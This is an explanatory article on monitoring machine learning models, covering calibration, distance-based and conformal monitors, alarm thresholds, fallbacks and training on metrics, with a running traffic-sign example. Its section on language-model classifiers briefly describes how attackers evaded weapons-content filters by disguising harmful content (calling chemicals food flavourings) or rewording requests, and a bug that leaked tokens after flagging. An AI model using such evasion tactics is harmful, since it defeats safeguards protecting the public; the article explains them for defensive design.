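# Monitoring Machine Learning Models After Prediction, During Training and in Service

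## What a safety check is and where it can be placed

Monitoring means checking what a trained machine learning model does so that people can catch its mistakes before they cause harm. A model might name the road sign in a photograph, estimate a patient's chance of surviving the next month, or answer a question in plain English. All such models make mistakes, often without any visible fault. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system can stay online and return well-formed answers while its accuracy or fairness gets worse.

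A monitor is a safety check that reads a model's inputs, internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer) or outputs, and raises an alarm or blocks a prediction. Engineers can attach a monitor to a finished model, use its score during training, or run it on incoming cases while the model is in service.

A hypothetical classifier in a car names the traffic signs in photographs. On a test of 10,000 photographs, it gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. What a safety check can do about those errors depends on where the engineers put it. Knowing how the classifier arrived at its answers helps explain why.

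### How a model learns

The developers begin with photographs whose signs they already know. Each photograph is an input and its correct sign is the label; practitioners call learning from such pairs supervised learning. The model itself is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them in a loop, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online textbook, explains roughly as follows:

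1. The model reads some photographs and outputs a probability for every possible sign.
2. A loss function turns the gap between those probabilities and the labels into a single number, where lower is better.
3. An algorithm computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
4. The algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop starts again.

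Training lowers the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the model and ℓ is the loss on one example. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Developers use it in place of the true risk, the average loss over the whole population of cases, which they typically cannot compute.

Passengers in the car care about a metric, such as the share of signs the model misreads, rather than about ℓ. Training cannot optimize that metric directly, because the error rate is based on a count. A tiny change to one weight almost never changes the predicted sign for any photograph, so the count stays at 500 and the gradient is zero. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the metric. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.01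 when the model gives the correct sign a probability of 0.99 and 0.67 when it gives 0.51, although the error rate counts both predictions as right. When the model gives the correct sign a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9.

Loss and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose another round of training raises the probability the model gives the correct sign from 0.49 to 0.51 on twenty photographs it had been getting wrong, and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.0001 on ten others it was already getting wrong. The model now makes twenty fewer errors, but its total loss has risen by about 68. This also happens in practice. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which loss on held-out data rose while accuracy held steady or improved, because a few examples had extremely large losses.

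A metric can influence the final model without entering the gradient. Developers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one that scores best on the metric. Apicella and colleagues tested this on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, measuring how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best one in the run. When training ran to its planned end, choosing by the target metric often matched or beat choosing by a loss. When the same score also determined when to stop training, choosing by a metric could do worse, and no criterion was best in every case.

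Gains in offline validation metrics can also fail to produce gains in live performance, which *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) describes as a frequent problem in industry.

### Dividing the data

A model can memorise its training photographs, so developers split their labelled data by purpose. They use training data to fit the weights and validation data to make other choices, such as which checkpoint to keep. They hold back test data until the end to get an independent estimate of performance. The European Union's AI Act defines all three similarly (European Commission, *Article 3*).

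Article 3 does not define calibration data, which are important for monitors. These are labelled cases that a team keeps out of training and uses to set an alarm threshold, rescale the model's probabilities (as in temperature scaling) or decide how many candidate labels to output (as in conformal prediction). The closest legal category is validation data, which covers the tuning of "non-learnable parameters".

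A model is usually more confident on photographs it trained on than on new ones, so a confidence threshold that flags 5% of the correct predictions on training photographs will probably flag many more of them on the road. Picking the threshold on the test set causes a different problem, because the team then reports the monitor's performance on the same cases it used to tune the monitor.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines the test error as the mean number of mistakes on held-out cases, here 500/10,000, and treats it as an estimate of the error on the whole distribution that the data came from. For this estimate to be valid, the training and test sets must both come from that distribution and share no examples. Once the car is on the road, nobody can guarantee that the new photographs come from the same distribution.

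### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it now receives. Write X for the input and Y for the label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X,Y) moves:

- Covariate shift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) alone. The inputs look different but the right answer for any given input is the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and goes to work at night.
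- Label shift changes P(Y) and leaves P(X|Y) alone. A disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay as they were, to borrow the case in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*.
- Concept shift changes P(Y|X), in the strict version with P(X) fixed. Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and the same patient now gets a different label.

Drift is shift that develops over time. One example from the textbook is traffic camera lenses that wear and slowly degrade the picture. Authors name shifts differently, so the formula is a better guide to which shift is meant than the name. For example, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a change in the model's own predictions.

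Some shifts cannot be detected from the inputs alone. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of all cats becoming dogs overnight, and all dogs cats, while the photographs stay the same. Only new labels would reveal the change, and labels are often missing in service. The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues describes the usual workaround, which is to treat drift in the inputs or the predictions as a proxy for falling performance. This proxy can be wrong, because a model may still perform well when the inputs drift, for example to night-time photographs, and may fail when there is no visible drift.

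### Counting false alarms and missed errors

A monitor can be designed to flag unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions, and much research has aimed at the first. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is of a kind absent from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that OOD detection is the wrong target for a safety monitor. In its experiments, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by OOD detection did not show which one was best at finding errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also argues that a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

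Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, agree that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, yet they keep out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors as one of three layers, alongside monitors for operating conditions and for anomalous model behaviour. That seems reasonable for design, but a monitor tested on the traffic signs should be scored on whether it detects misread signs.

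Suppose the monitor raises 875 alarms on the 10,000 predictions, 400 of them on errors and 475 on correct predictions. Two rates follow, which Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, list under the names false positive rate and false negative rate:

- The false alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that set off an alarm, 475/9,500 = 5%.
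- The missed-error rate is the share of errors that set off no alarm, 100/500 = 20%.

Neither rate is the share of alarms that are false, which here is 475/875, or 54%. People mix these up constantly.

Both rates depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's scores over all thresholds. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) studies a monitor that detects incorrect software tool calls by language models. The paper defines AUROC as the probability that a random incorrect call gets a higher score than a random correct one. Chance performance is 0.5, and perfect separation is 1. The traffic signs form 500 × 9,500 = 4.75 million pairs of one incorrect and one correct prediction, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the monitor gives the incorrect prediction the higher score in 90% of them.

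A high AUROC does not determine how well a monitor performs at the threshold in use. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% missed-error rate could have an AUROC anywhere between 0.76 and 0.99, depending on how it behaves at other thresholds. AUROC is also unaffected by how common errors are. This makes it useful for comparing models with different error rates, but it does not reflect the share of alarms that are false, which an operator would want to know. If a better classifier made only 50 errors in 10,000 predictions and the monitor kept the same two rates, it would catch 40 errors and raise about 498 false alarms, so roughly 93% of alarms would be false.

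For a monitor that watches a stream, the unit for counting errors changes. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) scores monitors of sensor networks per sensor. An alarm is false if the sensor is healthy or its fault has not yet begun, and a faulty sensor that never triggers an alarm is a miss. A 5% false alarm rate per photograph is therefore quite different from a 5% rate per camera. The evaluation also records detection delay, the time from the start of a fault to the alarm.

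### The three placements

A check that runs after each prediction doesn't change the model's weights. The classifier still makes its 500 errors, but the car withholds the 875 flagged answers and acts on the other 9,125, of which 100 are wrong. The error rate among the answers it uses drops from 5% to about 1.1%. The flagged answers include 475 correct ones, which the car also discards or passes to a fallback.

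Using a check during training produces a different classifier. The developers add the check's score to the loss, with a penalty weight that sets how much the score counts relative to the main task. Gradient updates then adjust the classifier's weights to reduce this combined loss. The figure of 500 errors no longer applies, and the team has to run the test again because the new classifier might make 430 errors or 560.

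When a check is placed over the stream of predictions, the team looks at many predictions together. In the test, 8.75% of predictions triggered an alarm. If that share rises to 15% one week in November, something has changed, perhaps because of fog or a dirty lens, but the team can't tell from the figure alone which signs the model misread. Post-market monitoring, the AI Act's term for the in-service stage, is broader than any statistical test. It covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from use in order to spot a need for corrective action.

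In this scheme, a check can be both "post-hoc" and "continuous". "Post-hoc" means that someone added the check to a finished model without changing its weights, and "continuous" describes how the check runs. The safety monitors that Dario and colleagues discuss run continuously beside the model, and so does a plain confidence threshold that the car applies to every frame. It is clearer to ask separately whether the check's score changes the weights and whether the check judges one case or many.

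| | Judges one case | Judges many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay fixed | Withhold any sign that the model names with less than 80% confidence | Compare this week's share of alarms with last month's |
| Score changes the weights | Add a penalty for each training photograph that the model misreads with high confidence | Add a penalty when average loss at night exceeds average loss by day |

Checkpoint selection is hard to place in the table. A team that keeps the checkpoint with the best safety score is using the check to choose the weights, even though no gradient passes through the check.

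Ferreira and colleagues describe a trade-off between building a check into a model and adding it later. Optimising the predictor and its rejection rule together can improve performance on a specific task, but any change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole model. This is a poor fit for a field where many teams start from someone else's open-source model. A separate monitor also lets safety specialists work independently of the people who built the predictor. These are engineering arguments more than measurements, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that conflicting experiments rule out firm conclusions about which detection methods work. Evidence from live use is even scarcer. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, of which 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

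### Two questions for the evidence

Wherever the check is placed, the team should establish whether the resulting model is more robust, meaning that it classifies more signs correctly, including at night and in fog. They should also establish whether the monitor remains valid, meaning that its alarms still track errors at the rates the team measured. A post-hoc check cannot make the classifier more robust, because it does not change the weights, and the check's own error rates can drift as the data change. If the model is trained on the check's score, both its robustness and the monitor's validity become uncertain.

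Suppose the developers train the classifier to lower the monitor's score, and alarms fall from 875 to 300. The training may have worked, reducing errors from 500 to 150. Or the classifier may still make 480 errors, of which the monitor flags only 60, so the missed-error rate has risen from 20% to 87.5%. The alarm count is the same in both cases, so the team needs labelled photographs that were not used in the training to tell them apart.

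## Adding a check to a trained model and measuring its effect

The traffic-sign classifier is finished, and it misreads 500 of 10,000 test photographs. A team that wants to add a monitor, and to know whether the monitor helps, can work through five steps. They roughly follow the order in which Ferreira and colleagues arrange their survey:

1. Name the threat, meaning the mistakes or inputs that could cause harm.
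2. Choose a score that separates threatening cases from harmless ones.
3. Set the alarm threshold on held-out data.
4. Choose the fallback, which is what the system does after an alarm.
5. Measure the whole system with the monitor and the fallback in place.

### Naming the threat

"Misread signs" covers several problems that need different remedies. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish five: ordinary errors on familiar data, objects the model has no class for, images degraded by weather or a faulty sensor, familiar objects in an unfamiliar state (an overturned truck), and deliberate attacks. A backup camera helps when the main one fails, but not when the classifier has no class for the sign.

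Errors also differ in severity. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is worse than reading a limit of 30 as 20 (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*). Ideally, the team would turn a safety goal into a rule that a monitor can test. For a mobile robot, "do not hit a person" becomes a check that the braking distance is shorter than the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Nobody can write such a rule for raw pixels, so most monitors of image classifiers try to detect wrong predictions in general.

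In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on critical machine learning systems, and five of them had trouble defining metrics or limits for a monitor to check. One interviewee could see only a model's inputs and outputs because the supplier would not share the details, which ruled out any score computed from internal activations.

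### Confidence and temperature

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each sign. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Logits of (4, 1, 0) for three signs give the first sign a probability of about 0.94. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability, falls below a threshold.

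This score takes almost no extra computation, since the classifier already produces it. But softmax only rescales numbers so that they add up to 1, and neural networks are often overconfident. A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are right.

Temperature scaling, the standard repair, divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 2, the logits (4, 1, 0) become (2, 0.5, 0), and the top probability drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The team picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration set and does not change the classifier's weights.

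Dividing by T keeps the logits in the same order, so the classifier predicts the same signs and makes the same 500 errors. But it can change which photographs the monitor flags. For example, a photograph with logits (4, 0, 0) and another with logits (3, 0, −10) have top probabilities of 0.96 and 0.95 at T = 1, but 0.79 and 0.82 at T = 2, so the classifier becomes less confident about the first photograph than the second. With only two classes, the photographs' order by confidence cannot change. A team that recalibrates therefore has to set its alarm threshold again.

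### Which calibrators work best

Temperature scaling has one parameter and applies the same correction to every class. Vector scaling gives each of k classes its own multiplier and offset, for 2k parameters. Matrix scaling also lets the logit of one class affect the probability of another, which takes k(k+1) parameters. With 43 kinds of sign, vector scaling has 86 parameters and matrix scaling has 1,892. Calibration sets are usually small, so matrix scaling tends to overfit them. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) applies temperature scaling first and then penalises the extra parameters, with a penalty that weakens as the calibration set grows.

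*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of calibration methods, using nearly 2,000 pairs of a dataset and a model, covering tables and images. It ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Calibration error alone would be a poor basis for ranking, because a method that gave every photograph the overall frequency of each sign would be roughly calibrated and score well, but be of no use.

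With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling came first on average, followed by structured vector scaling and then plain vector scaling. In the 20 image experiments, structured matrix scaling beat its competitors close to 95% of the time, while the uncalibrated model beat fewer than a fifth of its competitors. For two-class problems, the best methods were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling applied to the logits, and beta calibration, which all fit a smooth logistic curve. Binning methods replace each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin, which gives different predictions the same value, and on tabular data they often did worse than no calibration.

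The gains depend heavily on the model. On two-class tabular problems with older model types, the best calibrators won about 60% of their comparisons and the untouched model about 50%, which hardly justifies the effort. The comparison did not include language models. The same four people wrote both papers, so the method that won on multiclass problems is their own, but they have published the predictions and code so that others can rerun the comparison.

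For the traffic signs, structured matrix scaling looks like the best first choice, with temperature scaling as the baseline it has to beat.

### Distance from the training data

A network's later layers turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called its features, and photographs of the same sign tend to have similar features. A monitor can store where the training photographs' features lie and raise an alarm when a new photograph's features are far from them.

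One common version fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training features of each sign and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

d(z) = min over signs c of √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

Here z is the new photograph's features, μ_c is the average for sign c, and Σ describes how the training features spread around their averages. Suppose the training features have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 3 along another. A photograph three units from the centre along the first axis is at distance 3, while one three units away along the second is at distance 1, because training features often vary that much along the second axis. Another version measures the distance to the k-th nearest training photograph. It doesn't assume that the features follow a distribution of a particular shape, but it has to search the stored features for each new photograph.

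The team must also decide which layer to read. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on this, because the best layer depends on the dataset and on how the developers trained the network.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Split conformal prediction outputs a set of candidate signs, and it guarantees how often the set contains the right one. "Split" refers to keeping the calibration cases apart from the training data. With 99 calibration photographs and an error target of 10%, it works like this:

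1. For each calibration photograph, compute a score for the true sign, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave it.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the one at rank ⌈(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10)⌉ = 90, the 90th smallest.
3. For a new photograph, output every sign whose score is no higher than that value.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set contains every sign with a probability of at least 0.3.

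The guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the set for input X, Y is the true label and α is the error target. It assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the true sign's score on the new photograph is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the sets are then larger.

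The 90% is an average, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of photographs. If a tenth of the photographs come from night driving, coverage of 93% by day and 63% by night satisfies the guarantee. Coverage also depends on which photographs the team drew for calibration. It typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points with 99 photographs, and by about one with 999. If fog appears in service but was absent from the calibration set, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

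A 10% target is too loose for the sign classifier, whose first choice is right 95% of the time. To bring coverage down to 90%, the procedure has to output an empty set for at least about 5% of photographs. A 1% target makes more sense. It requires at least 99 calibration scores, and with exactly 99 it selects the largest.

Even then, the guarantee does not apply separately to the cases the car acts on. Suppose the car acts only when the set contains a single sign, which happens for 8,000 of 10,000 photographs. A 1% target allows about 100 of the 10,000 sets to miss the true sign. All 100 could be among the 8,000 the car acts on, which would make the error rate for those cases 1.25%. Developers can also build counterparts of confidence scores and prediction sets into a model during training.

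### Classifiers around language models

When the output is a passage of text, developers often use a second trained model as the check. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. After each token (a word or part of one), this output classifier estimates the probability that the full response will be harmful, and the system stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. A separate classifier reads the user's request. Attackers got past both classifiers by having the model disguise harmful content, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, switched to a classifier that reads the request and response together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses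 in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, which is encouraging, but the counts are small. In the final version, a probe, a small classifier that reads Claude's activations, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% to the computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The classifier in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reads a written policy each time it runs, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it, though classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude assess each conversation after replying. With Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger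 classifier flags, at a 1% false-positive rate, but the 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier misses.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the team uses the maximum softmax probability and has 2,000 labelled calibration photographs, of which the model classifies 1,900 correctly. For a 10% false alarm rate, the team sorts the confidence values of those 1,900 and sets the threshold at the 190th lowest. It then counts how many of the 100 errors fall below the threshold, say 80.

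The false alarm rate is more reliable than the share of errors caught. It is estimated from 1,900 cases and is probably within one or two points of the truth. The 80% is estimated from 100 cases, so the true share could easily be 72% or 88%. A better classifier makes this estimate less certain because it leaves fewer errors for calibrating the monitor. The team could instead fix the share of errors caught and accept the resulting false alarm rate, but the threshold would then depend on those few errors.

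Cunningham and colleagues use both rules in an intermediate version of their system. They set the threshold for the second stage, which uses more compute and can block a response, to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The first stage uses less compute and only passes cases to the second, so they set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. At that threshold, it passes on about 10% of traffic.

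Held-out data are a poor measure of how well a monitor withstands an opponent who looks for its blind spots. Unlike a traffic sign, someone trying to extract weapons instructions can adapt to the threshold by rewording the request until one version gets through. Both Anthropic papers therefore rely on paid attackers as well as test sets.

### Choosing the fallback

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something better than act on the prediction. Ferreira and colleagues list several options, which are to switch to a simpler controller, use another sensor, clean up the image and try again, or give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when the model can't tell a car from a truck. In practice many systems hand control to a person or brake, but a handover is dangerous when there are two seconds to react, and so is braking on a motorway.

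When a check flags a question to a language model, a less capable model can answer it instead of the system refusing. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with a classifier that did this for almost all biology questions. Anthropic accepted many false alarms at first so that it could release the model for other uses. It then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses, but it gives no number, so readers can't tell how the update changed the risk.

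### Measuring the whole system

On the 10,000 test photographs, the confidence monitor catches 400 of the 500 errors and flags 950 of the 9,500 correct predictions.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct predictions | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The car acts on 8,650 predictions, and 100 of them are wrong, which is 1.2% instead of 5%. Of the 1,350 alarms, 400 (30%) are right.

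Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that also work when mistakes differ in their consequences. They need a safety score and a mission score, which say how safe and how useful the system's future is after a given prediction. Each measure is an average over the test cases:

- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the safety score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score that a perfect model would earn minus the safety score with the monitor.
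- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the mission score with it.

For plain classification, they set the safety score to 0 when the system accepts a wrong prediction and 1 otherwise, and the mission score to 0 when it rejects a correct prediction and 1 otherwise. The traffic-sign monitor then has a safety gain of 400/10,000 = 0.04, a residual hazard of 0.01 and an availability cost of 0.095. Safety gain and residual hazard always add to the hazard of the model without a monitor, here 0.05. Dividing each by 0.05 gives the shares of errors the monitor catches (80%) and misses (20%). Dividing the availability cost by 0.95, the share of predictions that are correct, gives the false alarm rate of 10%.

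Weighting errors by severity can change the measured benefit of a monitor. Suppose 50 of the 500 errors are misread stop signs that count ten times as much as the others, and the monitor catches only 20 of them along with 380 minor errors. It still catches 80% of errors but removes only 61% of the hazard.

The fallback makes mistakes too. If a person takes over the 1,350 flagged photographs and misreads 2% of them, that adds 27 errors to the 100 the monitor missed. An error rate of 10%, which is possible if the flagged photographs are hard for people as well, adds 135. The whole system then makes 235 errors, more than half from the fallback.

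A driving simulation by Guerin and colleagues shows that a monitor can do well on single predictions but much less well in a whole system. In 53 simulations with various image faults, a car with a pedestrian detector drove down a city street until someone stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and whether detected objects appeared or vanished implausibly between frames, and the car braked at any alarm. Scored frame by frame, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187 and a residual hazard of 0.060, which means it caught about three quarters of the detector's errors, and its availability cost was only 0.065. However, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's availability by 80%.

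One alarm anywhere in a run of 220 frames stopped the car permanently, so a modest false alarm rate per frame became a very high one per trip. The 80% partly reflects this simplification, and a car that could start again would have lost less. In the paper's drone-landing example, rejecting a safe landing zone could even reduce safety, because there might be no other safe place to land.

Testing the whole system also reveals faults unrelated to the score. In the trials reported by Sharma and colleagues, one apparent success came from a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

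### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be very different from detecting errors. In the traffic-sign example, suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs were taken while driving at night, and the training data had no such photographs. The classifier misreads 200 of these and 300 of the daytime ones. A detector that perfectly separates night from day has an AUROC of 1 for that task. Used as a safety monitor, it catches 200 of the 500 errors, raises 800 false alarms and leaves 300 errors among the 9,000 photographs it accepts, an error rate of 3.3%.

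A test of how well a monitor detects unusual inputs measures only whether it picks out the photographs labeled unusual. The monitor's score would be the same if the classifier read every night photograph correctly or none of them. Dario and colleagues call the inputs that a particular model handles acceptably its scope, and they use "out-of-model-scope" for monitors meant to detect inputs outside it. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs can have different scopes, so a monitor that suits one may not suit the other.

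Guerin and colleagues tried both tests on the same two monitors. They trained a small network to recognise ten kinds of object and changed the brightness of the test images. One monitor looked for outliers in the network's own features, and the other looked for them in the features of an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The autoencoder monitor was much better at finding the altered images. The published scores imply that it flagged about 57% of wrong predictions and 45% of correct ones, while the other monitor flagged about 23% of each, which is no better than flagging images at random. The researchers kept the monitors simple to show how the metrics work, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best distance scores perform. But they do show that a monitor can respond to real differences between images and still be almost useless for finding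 errors.

The survey by Ferreira and colleagues reports a similar pattern for scores based on softmax outputs. These scores have detected new classes, altered images and attacks well, but seem to do worse at detecting actual errors. When a sign is not among the classifier's labels, any answer is wrong, so detecting the new class also detects an error. An image affected by rain, dusk or an unusual camera angle may still be classified correctly, so flagging it as unusual may not identify an error.

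### What a post-hoc check can and cannot do

A team can add, test and replace any of these checks without retraining the model, which matters most when the model comes from a supplier. Anthropic's biology update changed the classifier around Fable 5 within weeks of launch.

Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply to one monitor with one model in one setting. If the team changes the traffic-sign classifier, the 80% and 10% figures are out of date, and the team needs to calibrate and test the monitor again even if its code is the same.

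A check that reads only the classifier's output cannot recover information the network discarded. Suppose a classifier gives 100 photographs the same 0.8 probability of "stop". It is right about all 60 photographs of clear signs and half of the 40 photographs of dirty ones. That makes 80 correct, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated on these photographs, but no threshold or rescaling can separate the clear signs from the dirty ones because the check receives the same number for each. Berta and colleagues state the general result that a calibrator applied to a model's predictions can preserve or reduce the model's ability to tell cases apart, but never increase it. A monitor with another source of information can do better. The drone in Guerin and colleagues shrinks its camera image to save time, and its monitor re-examines possible landing sites in the full-resolution image.

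A trained monitor can become less reliable under the same conditions that cause the main model to fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, found that data unlike the training set remain difficult for both probes and separate language-model classifiers.

Rejecting a prediction also does not correct it, so the 400 photographs whose errors the monitor caught still lack a correct reading. An engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues objected to systems that had come to rely on the monitor instead of the model for safety, and argued that safety should come from the two together. If the classifier got worse and misread 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs, a monitor that still caught 80% of errors and flagged 10% of correct predictions would let through 400 errors among 7,600 accepted cases. That error rate, 5.3%, is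 slightly higher than the original classifier's rate without a monitor.

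## Turning a metric or a safety limit into a loss function

The developers can reduce a particular kind of mistake, instead of only flagging it, by writing the quantity they care about into the loss and training again. Suppose they are most worried about stop signs. They want high recall, the share of stop signs that the classifier catches, and high precision, the share of its "stop" readings that are right. They may also set a limit, such as reading at most 1% of other signs as "stop". The classifier gives each photograph a stop score s and reads "stop" when s is above a threshold t.

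### Smoothing a count

*Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (Peng, Travadi and colleagues, 2025) explains that recall, precision and false alarm rates come from counts, so they have the same zero gradient as the error rate. Each photograph adds 1 to a count if its score s is above the threshold t, and 0 otherwise, so a stop sign that scores just below the threshold provides no more gradient than one that scores far below it.

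A surrogate replaces the step with a smooth curve, most commonly the sigmoid σ((s − t)/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the temperature τ sets how steep the curve is. A stop sign whose score s is 0.5 below the threshold t adds 0 to the true count. With τ = 1, it adds 0.38 to the smoothed count, and the gradient with respect to its score is 0.24. With τ = 0.1, it adds 0.007 and the gradient drops to 0.07. With τ = 0.01, both are practically zero. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same sigmoid to make average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, trainable for similarity models.

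A gentle sigmoid misstates the metric, but a steep one brings back the original problem. Peng and colleagues show this on a toy dataset with one input, where a fifth of the points are positive. True precision reaches 100% once the threshold is high enough to exclude every negative. With a fairly gentle sigmoid, the smoothed precision never reached 80%, so a 90% limit looked impossible to meet. With a steeper one, the gradient was negligible over a large range of thresholds.

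The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(s − t)), with y = +1 for stop signs and −1 for other signs, is never smaller than the 0-or-1 error it replaces. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (Eban, Schain and colleagues, 2017) uses this to bound the counts. The sum of one minus the hinge loss over the stop signs is at most the number of true positives, and the sum of the hinge loss over the other signs is at least the number of false positives. If the precision calculated from these bounds meets a 90% limit, so does the true precision on the same photographs. But the bounds can be very loose. A stop sign that scores 2 below the threshold has a hinge loss of 3 and counts as −2 true positives, so a few badly misclassified photographs can cancel out many correctly classified ones.

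### Metrics that do not average over batches

Developers usually train on small batches of photographs. This works for cross-entropy because the loss is an average over examples, so the gradients of random batches average out to the gradient of the whole loss. Many metrics are not averages over examples, and researchers call them non-decomposable. One example is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

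| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Second batch | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the two scores | | | | 0.73 |
| Both batches pooled | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.78 |

Averaging F1 over batches instead of computing it on the pooled data lowers the score from 0.78 to 0.73 and changes what the training rewards. Correcting the one missed stop sign raises the batch average by 0.167, about eight times as much as the 0.021 from removing one of the four false alarms. On the pooled data, the same two corrections raise F1 by 0.051 and 0.036. Training on batch F1 thus gives extra weight to stop signs that happen to land in batches with few others.

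One remedy is to carry totals across batches. Sanyal, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Non-decomposable Measures with Deep Networks*, keep running totals of a smoothed score for positives and for negatives, and use them to weight each class. Each update then follows a weighted sum over examples, which does average over batches. On the a9a benchmark, their methods reached an F-measure of about 0.68 in fewer than 10 batches, compared with more than 80 for cross-entropy. This is a gain in speed and doesn't show that cross-entropy would have ended up with a worse model.

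For models that output sequences, *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) avoids the problem by enlarging the model's state to include the last few words. Metrics such as BLEU compare a translation with a reference by counting matching phrases. With the larger state, these counts become sums over single steps. The paper argues that training can use these sums instead of noisy estimates from sampled sentences.

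### A penalty with a fixed weight

The simplest construction adds the safety score to the main loss with a fixed penalty weight λ:

L(w) = R(w) + λω(w)

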